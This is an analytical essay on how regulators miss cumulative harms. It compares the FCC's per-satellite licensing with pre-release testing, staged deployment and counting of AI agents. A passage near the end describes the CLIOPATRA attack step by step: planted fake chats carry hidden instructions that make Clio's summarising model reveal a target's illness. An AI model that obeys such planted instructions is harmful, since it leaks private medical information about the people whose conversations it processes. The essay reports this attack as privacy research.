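The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions before taking them. An agency can exempt classes of action that it considers harmless. According to Pirate Wires, the FCC has not required detailed environmental assessments of satellites by default since 1986. Anyone who thought a particular licence needed an assessment could petition, but had to set out the reasons "in detail", so the burden of proof fell on objectors.

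The FCC reviews the risks of collisions and falling fragments. In the *Order and Authorization* (2026), which licensed a single satellite, staff applied two of the rules. One treats a satellite's risk of hitting a large object as zero while it can steer effectively. The other requires each spacecraft to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a human casualty when it falls.

Neither rule totals the risk across satellites. The collision rule treats the risk from any satellite that can steer as zero, so the total for a fleet of them is also zero, whatever its size. Hugh Lewis estimates a residual risk of one in a million per manoeuvre. At that rate, Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres over the latest six months carried about a 19 percent chance of a collision. The casualty rule also ignores fleet size. Ten thousand satellites that each only just met the limit would cause about one casualty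 in total, and a million would cause about a hundred, although many satellites are far safer than the limit requires.

The FCC knew about the gap and had asked for comments on collision risk in systems of many satellites (Federal Register, 2020). In July 2026 it wrote that it had adopted no rules on this risk and that its existing rules "do not consider aggregate collision risks or casualty risks for satellite constellations".

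### From 7,500 satellites to a million

SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch 29,988 second-generation Starlink satellites. In December 2022 the FCC approved 7,500 and put off a decision on the rest. Objectors had warned about pollution from re-entering satellites. The FCC answered that the objectors had not shown the effects specifically enough to justify an environmental study, since the science was uncertain and a government review had recommended more research.

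The International Dark-Sky Association, which campaigns against light pollution, challenged the licence in court and lost. In *International Dark-Sky Association v. FCC* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FCC's approach. The FCC had assumed that NEPA applied, without deciding whether the law covers space, and then asked whether objectors had shown enough to require a study. The judges had to decide whether the agency had acted lawfully and reasonably on the evidence it had, so their ruling does not establish that the satellites are harmless.

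In January 2026, the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) approved another 7,500 satellites and again deferred the remaining 14,988. "We proceed incrementally here," the agency wrote. It had looked at how the satellites already in orbit performed, but it also approved an upgraded design that it admitted was untested there. SpaceX must report every six months on close approaches, failures and re-entries. It must also stop launching if its failed satellites add up to more than 100 "object years", the total time they stay in orbit after failing. Twenty-six failed satellites that each stayed in orbit for four years would exceed the limit. SpaceX could then resume launching only after the FCC had approved a new plan.

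That condition is unusual because it applies to a total. The limit stays at 100 however many satellites SpaceX launches, so if the fleet doubles, the share that can fail has to halve.

The next decision was on Reflect Orbital's application to test a mirror on one satellite, Earendil-1. The company wants to sell sunlight at night by reflecting it from orbit. More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC, as did astronomers and environmental groups, and many of them feared the tens of thousands of mirrors that might follow. In July 2026 the FCC licensed the test for two years and declined to consider its environmental effects "either as a precursor to or cumulatively as part of a larger constellation". It promised to judge any later application on its own merits.

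The FCC had also narrowed its view of its own powers. In January it had described monitoring Starlink's effects on astronomy as part of its public interest duty. Six months later it held that harm to optical astronomy fell outside its review of Earendil-1.

Two weeks after the mirror decision, the FCC replaced its satellite licensing rules with a new set called Part 100. The FCC calls this a "default to yes" system (*Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, 2026). If an application complies with the rules, staff presume that it serves the public interest. They look harder only at applications in seven categories, which include requests for waivers, foreign ownership and limits on available spectrum, but not fleet size. The new rules do add one safeguard against crowding by requiring operators to share data that help others track their satellites (FCC, 2026).

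On 30 September the FCC voted to exempt space activities from environmental review (Jewett, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*, 2026; SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). In a draft published beforehand, the FCC had proposed to find that launching, deploying and operating satellites are not "major federal actions", the only actions NEPA covers. On that reading, objectors can no longer petition for a NEPA review of these activities.

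SpaceX had meanwhile applied, on 30 January, for a system of up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres in orbit, according to the FCC's public notice (2026). The FCC approved all of them on 25 November. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that they are in addition to the 42,000 Starlinks SpaceX plans. According to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), the FCC found that the fleet complied with its debris rules and that deploying it "serves the public interest", and it set aside environmental objections as outside its authority.

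The licence permits a million satellites, so reviewers had to assess the plan at that number, even though Adam Becker, an astrophysicist, told the Associated Press that the plan was "a fantasy" and would never happen. He may be right about the engineering.

### The case for a narrow review

The FCC's best argument is that Congress gave it power over radio, and courts have struck down its rules when it went further. It quotes the Supreme Court, which said that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants the power. A court might therefore have struck down a licence condition about mirrors.

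The agency also argues that a new obligation for a whole industry belongs in a general rule, which everyone affected can comment on. If staff wrote such obligations into individual licences, similar companies could face different requirements. This is a fair objection to addressing cumulative harm one application at a time. The FCC adds that a single demonstration satellite is a way to find out what the technology does. Refusing the test because 50,000 mirrors might be harmful would prevent anyone from learning whether they are.

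Review also causes delay. Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, says the FCC has halved its backlog and that companies need rules suited to "hundreds of thousands of satellites". SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) cites the benefit of solar-powered computing to meet surging demand for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, expects commercial operations to more than double within a decade. It has proposed waiving requirements under 13 environmental laws for launch and re-entry licences, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026).

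Lawyers disagree about whether NEPA ever applied in orbit. TechFreedom's *FCC Should Declare NEPA Doesn't Apply to Outer Space Activities* argues that Congress passed the law a few months after the first Moon landing and could have mentioned space if it had wanted to. Satellite operators made a similar argument to the FCC. Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review* reports that seventeen state attorneys general and the District of Columbia opposed them, and it includes a warning that debris from uncontrolled re-entries could land on US soil.

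A narrow licence makes sense if somebody else examines what it leaves out. In January the FCC declined to study the environmental effects of Starlink launches because the FAA already did so, and in July the FAA proposed to waive the requirement to study them. The FCC says fleet-wide obligations belong in a general rule, but it has not adopted one six years after asking for comments on collision risk. After the November approval, the American Astronomical Society complained that no other licensing agency can take its concerns into account. Morgan Lewis writes of the need to find out "which regulator, if any," has authority over the remaining effects. The president has ordered the Department of Commerce to design a process for space activities that existing rules don't cover, and that process could fill part of the gap.

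When the FCC decided in January that no environmental study was needed, it noted SpaceX's commitment to work with researchers on ways to study re-entry. The commitment is welcome, but it has no deadline and doesn't oblige SpaceX to change anything if the results are bad.

### Three reasons a review misses the total

**Reviewing one system at a time can miss the risk of deploying many.** Reflect Orbital calculated a 1 in 119,400 chance that Earendil-1 would cause a casualty when it fell, more than ten times safer than the rule requires. Commenters worried about a fleet of up to 50,000. If every satellite in it carried the same risk, the fleet would cause 0.42 casualties on average, which is about a 34 percent chance of at least one. The FCC could approve each satellite based on its individual risk without ever considering the fleet's total risk.

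The FCC dismissed objectors' evidence about a large fleet as irrelevant to one satellite, then faulted those who objected to the single satellite for relying on the same studies. When a harm is cumulative, objectors cannot produce strong evidence against one unit, because the harm from one unit is negligible.

**The reviewer lacks authority over the effect.** SpaceX's November approval covered all one million satellites, so the unit under review was no longer too small. The FCC still did not weigh the effects on the atmosphere or the night sky, because it considered them outside its jurisdiction.

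**Nobody can measure the effect yet.** In 2022 the FCC considered metal from re-entering satellites and treated the uncertainty as a reason to go ahead. Before its next decision, in January 2026, researchers found spacecraft metal in stratospheric droplets and published estimates of the aluminium oxide from re-entries. Yet the FCC wrote that objectors had presented no new information. Viasat, a rival satellite company, had resubmitted its 2022 petition. A reviewer who waits for objectors to bring evidence can miss published research. The new studies had not shown damage, so the FCC might well have reached the same decision after reading them.

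Each problem needs its own remedy, and fixing the wrong one achieves little.

| Why the review misses the harm | Satellite case | AI case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit too small | One mirror satellite | One copy of an agent, tested alone | Review the planned total, including other operators' |
| No authority | The night sky | A tester of dangerous capabilities learns that agents will swamp a benefits office | Give the reviewer wider powers, or require a referral to someone who has them |
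| No measurement | Metal from re-entries | Gradual loss of trust; very rare harms | Fund research, record a baseline and limit the first release |

### What testers examine before an AI model's release

Tests of AI models before release concentrate on what a single model could do. Developers check whether it would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, whether it deceives its users, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and EU law counts a model's reach as part of what makes a risk "systemic". They could therefore include cumulative harms, but only if they identify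 those harms themselves.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government has in practice begun to license models. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether testers ask how many agents a model will run.

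Thirty days is long enough to run millions of test tasks but too short to detect effects that depend on other people or programs slowly adjusting. The rise in German petrol margins, for example, took about a year to begin.

Choosing the right unit to review is harder for AI than for satellites. SpaceX has to tell the FCC how many satellites it wants to launch, but an AI developer submits a single model, and its customers later decide how many agents to run on it, with which tools and for what purpose. Authority is also divided. An official who tests whether models can help with weapons doesn't oversee the queue at a benefits office, and that office has no say in whether a model is released.

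### No failures in 10,000 trials

Testing also runs into a statistical limit when the harm is rare. Suppose testers run an agent 10,000 times and nothing goes wrong. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. By the usual 95 percent standard, testers can rule out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The borderline case is

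e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system causes no harmful events in 10,000 trials, reviewers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 harmful events in a billion uses.

| Trials without an event | Highest rate not ruled out | Events that rate would cause in a billion uses |
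|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true number could be zero. The limits hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers wrote 100 situations and reworded each one 100 times, and the agent reacted to every rewording in the same way, they would have only 100 independent trials, and the limit would be 3 percent.

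Testers can rule out much lower rates of harm by testing dangerous situations directly, but only if they already know which situations are dangerous. Anthropic's researchers found a severely vulnerable user in roughly one of every 300 conversations with Claude. Suppose a certain harm occurs only in such conversations, and testers run 10,000 realistic examples of them without seeing it. The highest rate they can't rule out is 3 in 10,000 of those conversations, or about one in a million of all conversations. A billion conversations would then produce at most about 1,000 cases of the harm. If the testers had run 10,000 ordinary conversations instead, they could not have ruled out 300,000 cases.

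Running more trials doesn't help testers recognize the harm from a load that is small but certain. An agent's appeal takes five minutes of a clerk's time in every trial. Testers would see this each time and still have no reason to reject the agent, unless they multiplied those five minutes by the number of agents that would be deployed.

### Projecting the load at full scale

A reviewer can easily multiply one agent's effect by the number of agents a company plans to deploy, but can miss the combined effect of several companies' deployments. The benefits office, for example, can handle 100 more appeals a day, enough for 10,000 agents that each file one every hundred days. A company that deploys 6,000 agents would add 60 appeals a day, which the office can handle. If three companies each plan to deploy 6,000, each plan passes when reviewed alone, but together they would add 180 appeals a day.

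So even a review of an entire fleet can be too narrow. The reviewer needs a running total of the load already approved, and should compare each new application with the capacity that remains. Satellite regulators face the same problem. SpacePolicyOnline cites a list of nine companies that want to put data centres in orbit, five of them American. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) puts the applications then before the FCC at well over a million satellites in total.

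Companies will often be wrong about how many agents they will deploy, since they can't know how popular a product will be. The reviewer can instead ask the company how it would know when it was getting close to the office's limit of 10,000 agents.

The load per agent can also change after the review, when the operator updates the software. In 2022, SpaceX left room for later design changes by calculating the debris risk of its second-generation satellites with dimensions larger than those it intended to build. A reviewer of AI agents could similarly test an agent with the widest permissions and the most actions per day that the operator might ever allow. Only updates that exceed those limits would then need a new review.

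### Simulating a market of agents

When agents react to each other, a reviewer can't estimate their combined effects by multiplying the effects of one. The reviewer has to run many agents together, and researchers have begun to build tools for this. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describes one. In its experiments, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 sold for businesses such as restaurants. Each customer's agent received a request for particular items and features, searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers, and chose one to pay.

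The researchers set in advance what each customer wanted and what each business charged, so they could calculate the best possible outcome for customers and compare the agents' choices with it. The strongest models came close to that outcome when the search gave them the right businesses to choose from, but their results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times more valuable to a business than a better offer.

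A reviewer who gave one agent one good offer would never find this preference for quick answers. It matters only when several offers compete, and then it affects the whole market, because businesses that answer quickly win customers from businesses that would serve them better.

The experiment shows an incentive to make offers quickly, but doesn't show whether people would exploit it or remove it. The simulated businesses did not learn from one sale to the next that speed was winning. Real ones would, and might send instant, mediocre offers to every customer. Or the marketplace's owner might hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, which would remove the problem. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasts in 1976. He argued that they relied on patterns in past behaviour, even though people change their behaviour when the rules change.

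Simulated customers and businesses are probably also more alike than real ones, especially if they all run on a few models. The models in this experiment are now old, so a reviewer should repeat it with current models rather than reuse its numbers.

Reviewers can reduce these problems by letting the simulated businesses change their strategy between rounds and by swapping in different models. A result that appears in every variation deserves more attention than one that appears in a single set-up. Reviewers would benefit most from writing down a prediction before release, such as the share of purchases that will go to the first offer, and comparing it with real sales afterwards. After a few comparisons, they would know how far to trust the simulator.

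### Approving in stages

A limited first release can provide a large number of uses by real people who adapt, which neither tests nor simulations can. If the first million uses pass without a certain kind of harm, and someone was looking for it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3,000 events in a billion uses. For ten thousand laboratory trials without that harm, the limit would be 300,000.

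Some harms look smaller in the early stages of a deployment than they will be at full scale. A stage that deploys a fraction s of the final number of systems produces the same fraction of any load that grows in proportion to their number, but only about s² of the harm that comes from pairs of systems meeting. The 7,500 Starlink satellites approved in 2022 were a quarter of the number SpaceX had requested. If the whole fleet shared one region of space and no satellite steered, they would have about 6 percent of the full fleet's close approaches. The 15,000 now approved are half the number requested and would have 25 percent. A queue may have no delay at all in the first stage if it is still below capacity. Reviewers therefore have to project each stage's results forward to the next, and should not treat a lack of early problems as proof that later stages will be safe.

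The stage also has to include measurements of whatever was uncertain. The FCC required SpaceX to list the satellites that re-entered, but not to report what they were made of or where the metal went. Three years and thousands of satellites later, FCC staff faced the same uncertainty about the atmosphere as in 2022.

SpaceX's reports did provide some evidence about reliability. In the first year of the second generation, SpaceX reported two satellites that failed before it could dispose of them, compared with six in the first year of reports on the first generation. The FCC admits that the comparison is imperfect, because SpaceX had already been operating the older fleet for about two years when those reports began. The comparison also doesn't account for the number of satellites in each fleet, which further weakens it as evidence.

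Approving a fleet in stages protects people only if the reviewer can refuse the next stage. The FCC has kept that power over Starlink, at least for now. SpaceX asked for all 29,988 satellites, and the agency has twice declined to approve the full number. The November licence also has a timetable, but it sets minimums rather than limits. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Regulators set such deadlines so that companies don't reserve radio frequencies and leave them idle. At the minimum pace, SpaceX would add about 133,000 satellites a year between 2035 and 2038, and 250,000 a year after that. The fleet would grow fastest at the end, leaving the least time to notice an effect before the next 100,000 satellites go up.

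Refusal also gets harder with each stage, because customers come to depend on the service and investors have paid for the next expansion. A reviewer who wants a real choice should settle the terms before the first stage begins:

- what the operator will measure, and who checks it
- which result would block the next stage
- how long the stage lasts, which should be longer than any known delay in the effect (at least a year for pricing agents, judging by the petrol stations)
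- what happens if nobody decides in time

The number of agents should stay where it is until someone approves an increase. If increases were allowed by default, the operator could add agents unless the reviewer had found a reason to object, and when harm is cumulative, the reviewer may find that reason too late. It also helps to release the agents to some whole towns or offices first, so that the others can serve as a comparison.

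Deploying in stages doesn't help when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Nobody can take the copies back, so the review before release is the only chance to refuse deployment.

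## Counting deployed agents and recording what they do

An overseer who approves agents in stages has to know how many are running, and needs the same number to interpret any report of harm. Suppose a benefits office finds that agents filed 10 false appeals in January and 40 in June. The rate per agent rose only if the number of agents grew less than fourfold.

| Denominator | January | June | Rate of false appeals |
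|---|---|---|---|
| People using agents | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10, then 20 per 1,000 people |
| Registered agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10, then 4 per 1,000 agents |
| Actions by agents | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 100, then 20 per million actions |
| Appeals from all sources | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10, then 33 per 10,000 appeals |

The rate of false appeals per person doubled, while the rate per action fell by 80 percent. Both figures are correct. A developer will probably quote the rate per action, which is a fair measure of how reliable the software is at each step. But that rate is of little use to the office, whose staff still have 40 false appeals to deal with. An operator can also lower it without preventing any false appeals, for example by having the agent load every web page twice, which adds actions. An overseer should therefore record the number of cases and at least two denominators, including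 one that the operator can't inflate.

For correlated failures, the most useful number is how many copies are running at once, because that limits how many can fail in the same minute. The average number running equals the number started per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running times for Claude Code, its programming agent. Half of Claude Code's turns (stretches of work before it stops) lasted less than about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If people started a million turns a day and each took 45 seconds, about 520 would be running at any moment. If the same number of turns took 45 minutes each, about 31,000 would be running.

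Effects on a market often depend on *saturation*, the share of a population that uses or is exposed to the system. In the German petrol study, margins in places with two stations rose only when both stations had pricing software. Suppose half of the stations in these places adopted it. If they adopted it at random, both stations would have it in a quarter of the places. If stations in the same place always adopted it together, both would have it in half of the places. The number of agents is the same in both cases, so the overseer also needs to know where they are.

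### Usage logs

Agents are visible only in records that somebody chooses to keep, and the companies that run the models have the most detailed ones. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on Claude. Each call is a single request by an agent to do something such as run code or send an email. Claude judged 0.8 percent of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000.

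Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls from a customer's agent into one session, so it doesn't know how many agents made them. It also can't tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether a person checked the result afterwards. It can follow Claude Code's sessions from start to finish, but people use that product overwhelmingly for programming.

Counting by action also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of agents could be much smaller. If ten programming agents make 100 calls each and 500 reminder agents make two each, programming accounts for half of the calls and 2 percent of the agents.

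Each provider also has records of only its own models. An overseer who added up the providers' customer counts would count a business three times if its agents switched between three providers' models.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Conversations with an AI model contain medical, legal and business secrets, so a provider can't simply hand them over. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them:

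1. An AI model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its topic, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each topic into a list of numbers, so that similar topics get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the notes from each remaining group and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
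5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Clio shows analysts groups of conversations and the size of each group. When Tamkin and colleagues tried it on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it put 94 percent in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the computing cost is hardly a reason for a provider to refuse such a count.

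Clio can also reveal patterns that are not visible in any single conversation. In one case it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. An outsider who received only the privacy-protected summaries might not have been able to identify the network.

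Clio is a poor tool for finding rare harms because step 3 removes small groups. It also covers only what people and Claude wrote, not what happened next. Its results depend on how the analyst words the question. Anthropic found this in 2026 when it let three outside research groups use the system, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The researchers first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations. The researchers couldn't check whether a category was misleading because they received only categories and percentages, not the conversations.

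According to Anthropic's appendix, the pilot also left out all business customers and everyone who builds on Claude through its API. This is a large gap for someone overseeing deployed agents, since businesses run many of them.

The privacy protection has a weakness too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and submits fake chats that resemble that person's. The attacker submits one fewer fake than the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if the real chat joins it. Instructions hidden in the fakes then make the summarising model include the person's illness in its summary. In tests with invented patients, the attack recovered the illness from up to 65 percent of the target chats, though from fewer in larger samples. When it named an illness, it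 was almost never wrong.

Auditors from Imperial College London could not identify anyone in the pilot's data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. Their attack is a good reason to avoid publishing free-text summaries when an overseer needs only numbers.

### A census of agent tools

Agents act through tools, so a registry of tools gives some idea of what agents can do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools for tasks such as searching for tickets or sending money.

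Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. After removing duplicates, projects no user had starred and entries that weren't working servers, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act, for instance by editing a file or making a payment. Human experts agreed with 81 percent of its choices.

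Over those 16 months, tools that act rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. They made up only 36 percent of published tools, so counting tools instead of downloads would understate the shift.

The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers. Stein also had to count each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool for reading files and nine for changing them, a download adds nine to the count for action, even if the agent only ever reads. Downloads also don't measure how often developers use a server, which can range from never to thousands of times a day. The data leave out private tools and servers that run remotely without a download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out, but the shift towards action is probably too large to be just a product of the method.

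Stein also looked for signs that AI had helped write the servers, such as the credit line that some coding agents add automatically. Among new servers, the share with such signs in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. These signs don't show that AI worked alone. The method probably misses a lot of AI help. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged the documentation of 85 to be AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. The two methods measure different things, though, since a person can write the code and have a chatbot write the documentation.

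A registry is most useful as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which would give a financial regulator reason to ask banks what they were seeing. But general-purpose tools are becoming more common, and a registry can't show whether agents are using a web browser tool to file appeals or book flights. Agents that write their own tools as they need them would not appear in a registry.

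### Public lists and website traffic

Researchers have also compiled lists of agents from public information. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first such database. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers fewer systems in more depth, with 45 pieces of information on each of 30 products. It includes only prominent, general-purpose products that the public can use, so it leaves out companies' in-house agents and specialist ones. The researchers asked every developer for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

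The index lists products, so it can't be used to count deployed agents. One of the 30 products might have a thousand copies running and another a million. The index is more useful for finding parts that agents share, since most of the products depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

A website can try to count the agents that visit it. Browsers and agents usually send a line of text identifying themselves, and the site also receives the network address they come from. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products publish stable identifying text and addresses, so a site can recognise them. Six others look like a person using Chrome. A count of recognised agents is therefore a minimum, and it would fall if a popular product stopped identifying itself, even if its use had grown.

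### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could read its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the agents belonged to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. The site didn't limit registrations, so a short program could create millions. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person posting under an agent's name.

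*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that only about 185,000 of the accounts, or 12 percent, had posted or commented. If 1,700 agents had posted scams, they would be one in 880 registered agents but one in 109 active ones. If each of them had a different owner, one owner in ten would have an agent that posted scams.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's homepage showed more than 2.8 million agents. But *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 distinct agents in data collected from the site until 29 March. Anyone who used registrations to measure growth would have overestimated how much activity on the site had grown.

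The count of owners may also be too high. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identifies 18,651 accounts on the social network X that owned agents, and 30.9 percent of them had no followers. Some of these were probably throwaway accounts that one person created in bulk, though new users of X also start with no followers.

False identities inflate the total and hide which agents share an owner. One owner's 88 agents may all follow the same instructions, so an overseer who treated them as independent would underestimate how often they fail together.

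### Tying agents to someone responsible

Such counts would be more reliable if each agent had an identifier linked to the person or firm responsible for it, which Reid and colleagues call the agent's *principal*. In one design, an issuer checks the principal's identity and provides a digital credential, which the principal uses to sign an identifier for each agent. A website can check the signature to see who is responsible. One owner's 88 agents would then be counted as 88 agents with the same principal.

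Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests in a way that websites can verify. The signature proves that a request came from that product, but it doesn't identify the customer behind it.

No widely trusted issuer exists yet. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates for secure web connections and became nearly universal. The comparison is a little optimistic, because Let's Encrypt only has to confirm that an applicant controls a web address, which a computer can do in seconds. Confirming that a real person or firm is responsible for an agent takes an identity check.

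Identifiers also threaten privacy. If someone sends an agent to three websites to look up an illness, a lawyer and a debt adviser, a permanent identifier would let the websites link the visits. The agent could instead show each website a different pseudonym, and only the issuer could link them. But the websites could then no longer tell on their own that they were dealing with the same person, and the issuer would hold a very sensitive database.

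Evasion is harder to address. A dishonest operator can buy a stolen credential, set up shell companies or have its agents pose as people. A service can refuse agents without identifiers, but to catch those posing as people, it would also have to ask human visitors to prove they are human. This might be reasonable for a bank transfer but would be excessive for reading a news site.

A register kept by model providers would also miss agents that run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Reid and colleagues note that self-hosted agents have no natural issuer of identities, and that companies have no incentive to issue identities to agents they don't control. It would help to register whoever deploys the agent instead of whoever made the model, and to check identifiers at the shared resource. A benefits office, for example, could accept automated appeals only from registered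 deployers, whatever model they used. That would keep the office's own count reliable but wouldn't produce a national total.

### Reporting totals without exposing anyone

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitive pressure discourages providers from releasing usage data, which could reveal who their customers are. But an overseer often needs only the total across providers, which they can supply without disclosing their individual figures.

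Suppose the benefits office can cope with 10,000 agents, and companies A, B and C run 3,000, 5,000 and 4,000. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

- A and B agree on 50,000. A adds it and B subtracts it.
- A and C agree on 20,000. C adds it and A subtracts it.
- B and C agree on 70,000. B adds it and C subtracts it.

A reports 33,000, B reports 25,000 and C reports −46,000. The random numbers cancel out in the sum, which is 12,000, so the overseer learns that the agents together exceed the limit. Real systems use much larger random numbers so that the individual reports reveal nothing useful.

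Two of the companies could still work out the third's figure by pooling what they know. The overseer also can't tell from the reports whether a company lied, so an auditor would have to check each figure before the company disguised it.

In a different method, differential privacy, the provider protects individual people by adding random noise to each count before publishing it. If each person can change a count by at most one, noise of about 14 in either direction ensures that including any one person changes the probability of any published result by no more than about 11 percent. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 10,000. But hiding a customer that runs 1,000 agents would take noise of about 14,000, which would make the count useless. Cancelling random numbers therefore work better than noise for totals across a few large companies.

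Counts in fixed categories are also easier to protect than Clio's written summaries. Tamkin and colleagues say formal privacy guarantees are difficult to give for rich text, so they relied on several layers of filtering.

### A minimum record

To investigate a problem, the overseer needs more than the total number of deployed agents. A short record of each deployment would provide most of the missing information. The example below is for an invented company whose agents file benefit appeals.

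| Field | Example for March | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.1 until 14 March, then 4.2 | An update can change the load per agent, and other deployers may share the same fault |
| Deployer | Registered company and a named contact | Many accounts may belong to one principal |
| Number running | 400 on average, 2,600 in the busiest ten minutes | The average hides surges |
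| Sector | Benefit appeals in three named regions | Saturation depends on where the agents work |
| Permissions | May file up to 20 appeals a day without approval; may not make payments | This limits the worst case |
| Volume of actions | 52,000 tool calls, including 1,300 appeals filed | Only some actions affect other people |

The model provider could confirm the model's version and the number of calls to it, but only the deployer is likely to know the agent's sector and all its permissions. Even without a legal duty to report, an office could require the record before accepting automated appeals.

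The office can also compare the records with the appeals it received. If deployers accurately report 3,000 appeals and staff recognised only 2,400 as coming from agents, staff missed at least 600. Neither number would include appeals from unregistered agents that staff mistook for ordinary letters. To estimate those, staff could ask a random sample of the remaining applicants whether they had used an agent.

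## Detecting a small change in a population and tracing its cause

After counting the agents, the overseer can look for changes since they arrived. Suppose people who appeal to a benefits office wait 30 days on average for a decision, with a standard deviation of 20 days. If agents lengthen the average wait by 0.2 days, or about five hours, no applicant will notice, but the extra waiting over a million appeals will total 200,000 days.

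### How many cases it takes

To detect this delay, the overseer could compare n appeals from offices with agents and n from offices without. Write σ for the standard deviation of one person's wait and δ for the true difference between the two averages. Chance makes the measured difference vary, with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). By the usual standards, a test should give a false alarm only 5 percent of the time when there is no difference, and should find a real difference 80 percent of the time. To meet both, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of those standard deviations:

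δ = 2.8σ√(2/n), so n = 15.7σ²/δ², or roughly 16σ²/δ²

A delay of 0.2 days is 0.01σ, so the overseer needs about 157,000 appeals in each group to detect it. Detecting half that delay would take four times as many.

The formula assumes that the appeals are independent, but appeals to one office share staff and a backlog. If each office supplies m appeals and ρ is the correlation between waits at the same office, n must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The same factor made agents' failures vary more widely when they shared a model. With 1,000 appeals per office and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so each group needs 1.7 million appeals from about 1,700 offices. Collecting more appeals from each office barely helps, because even with an unlimited number, each group would still need nρ offices, or about 1,570.

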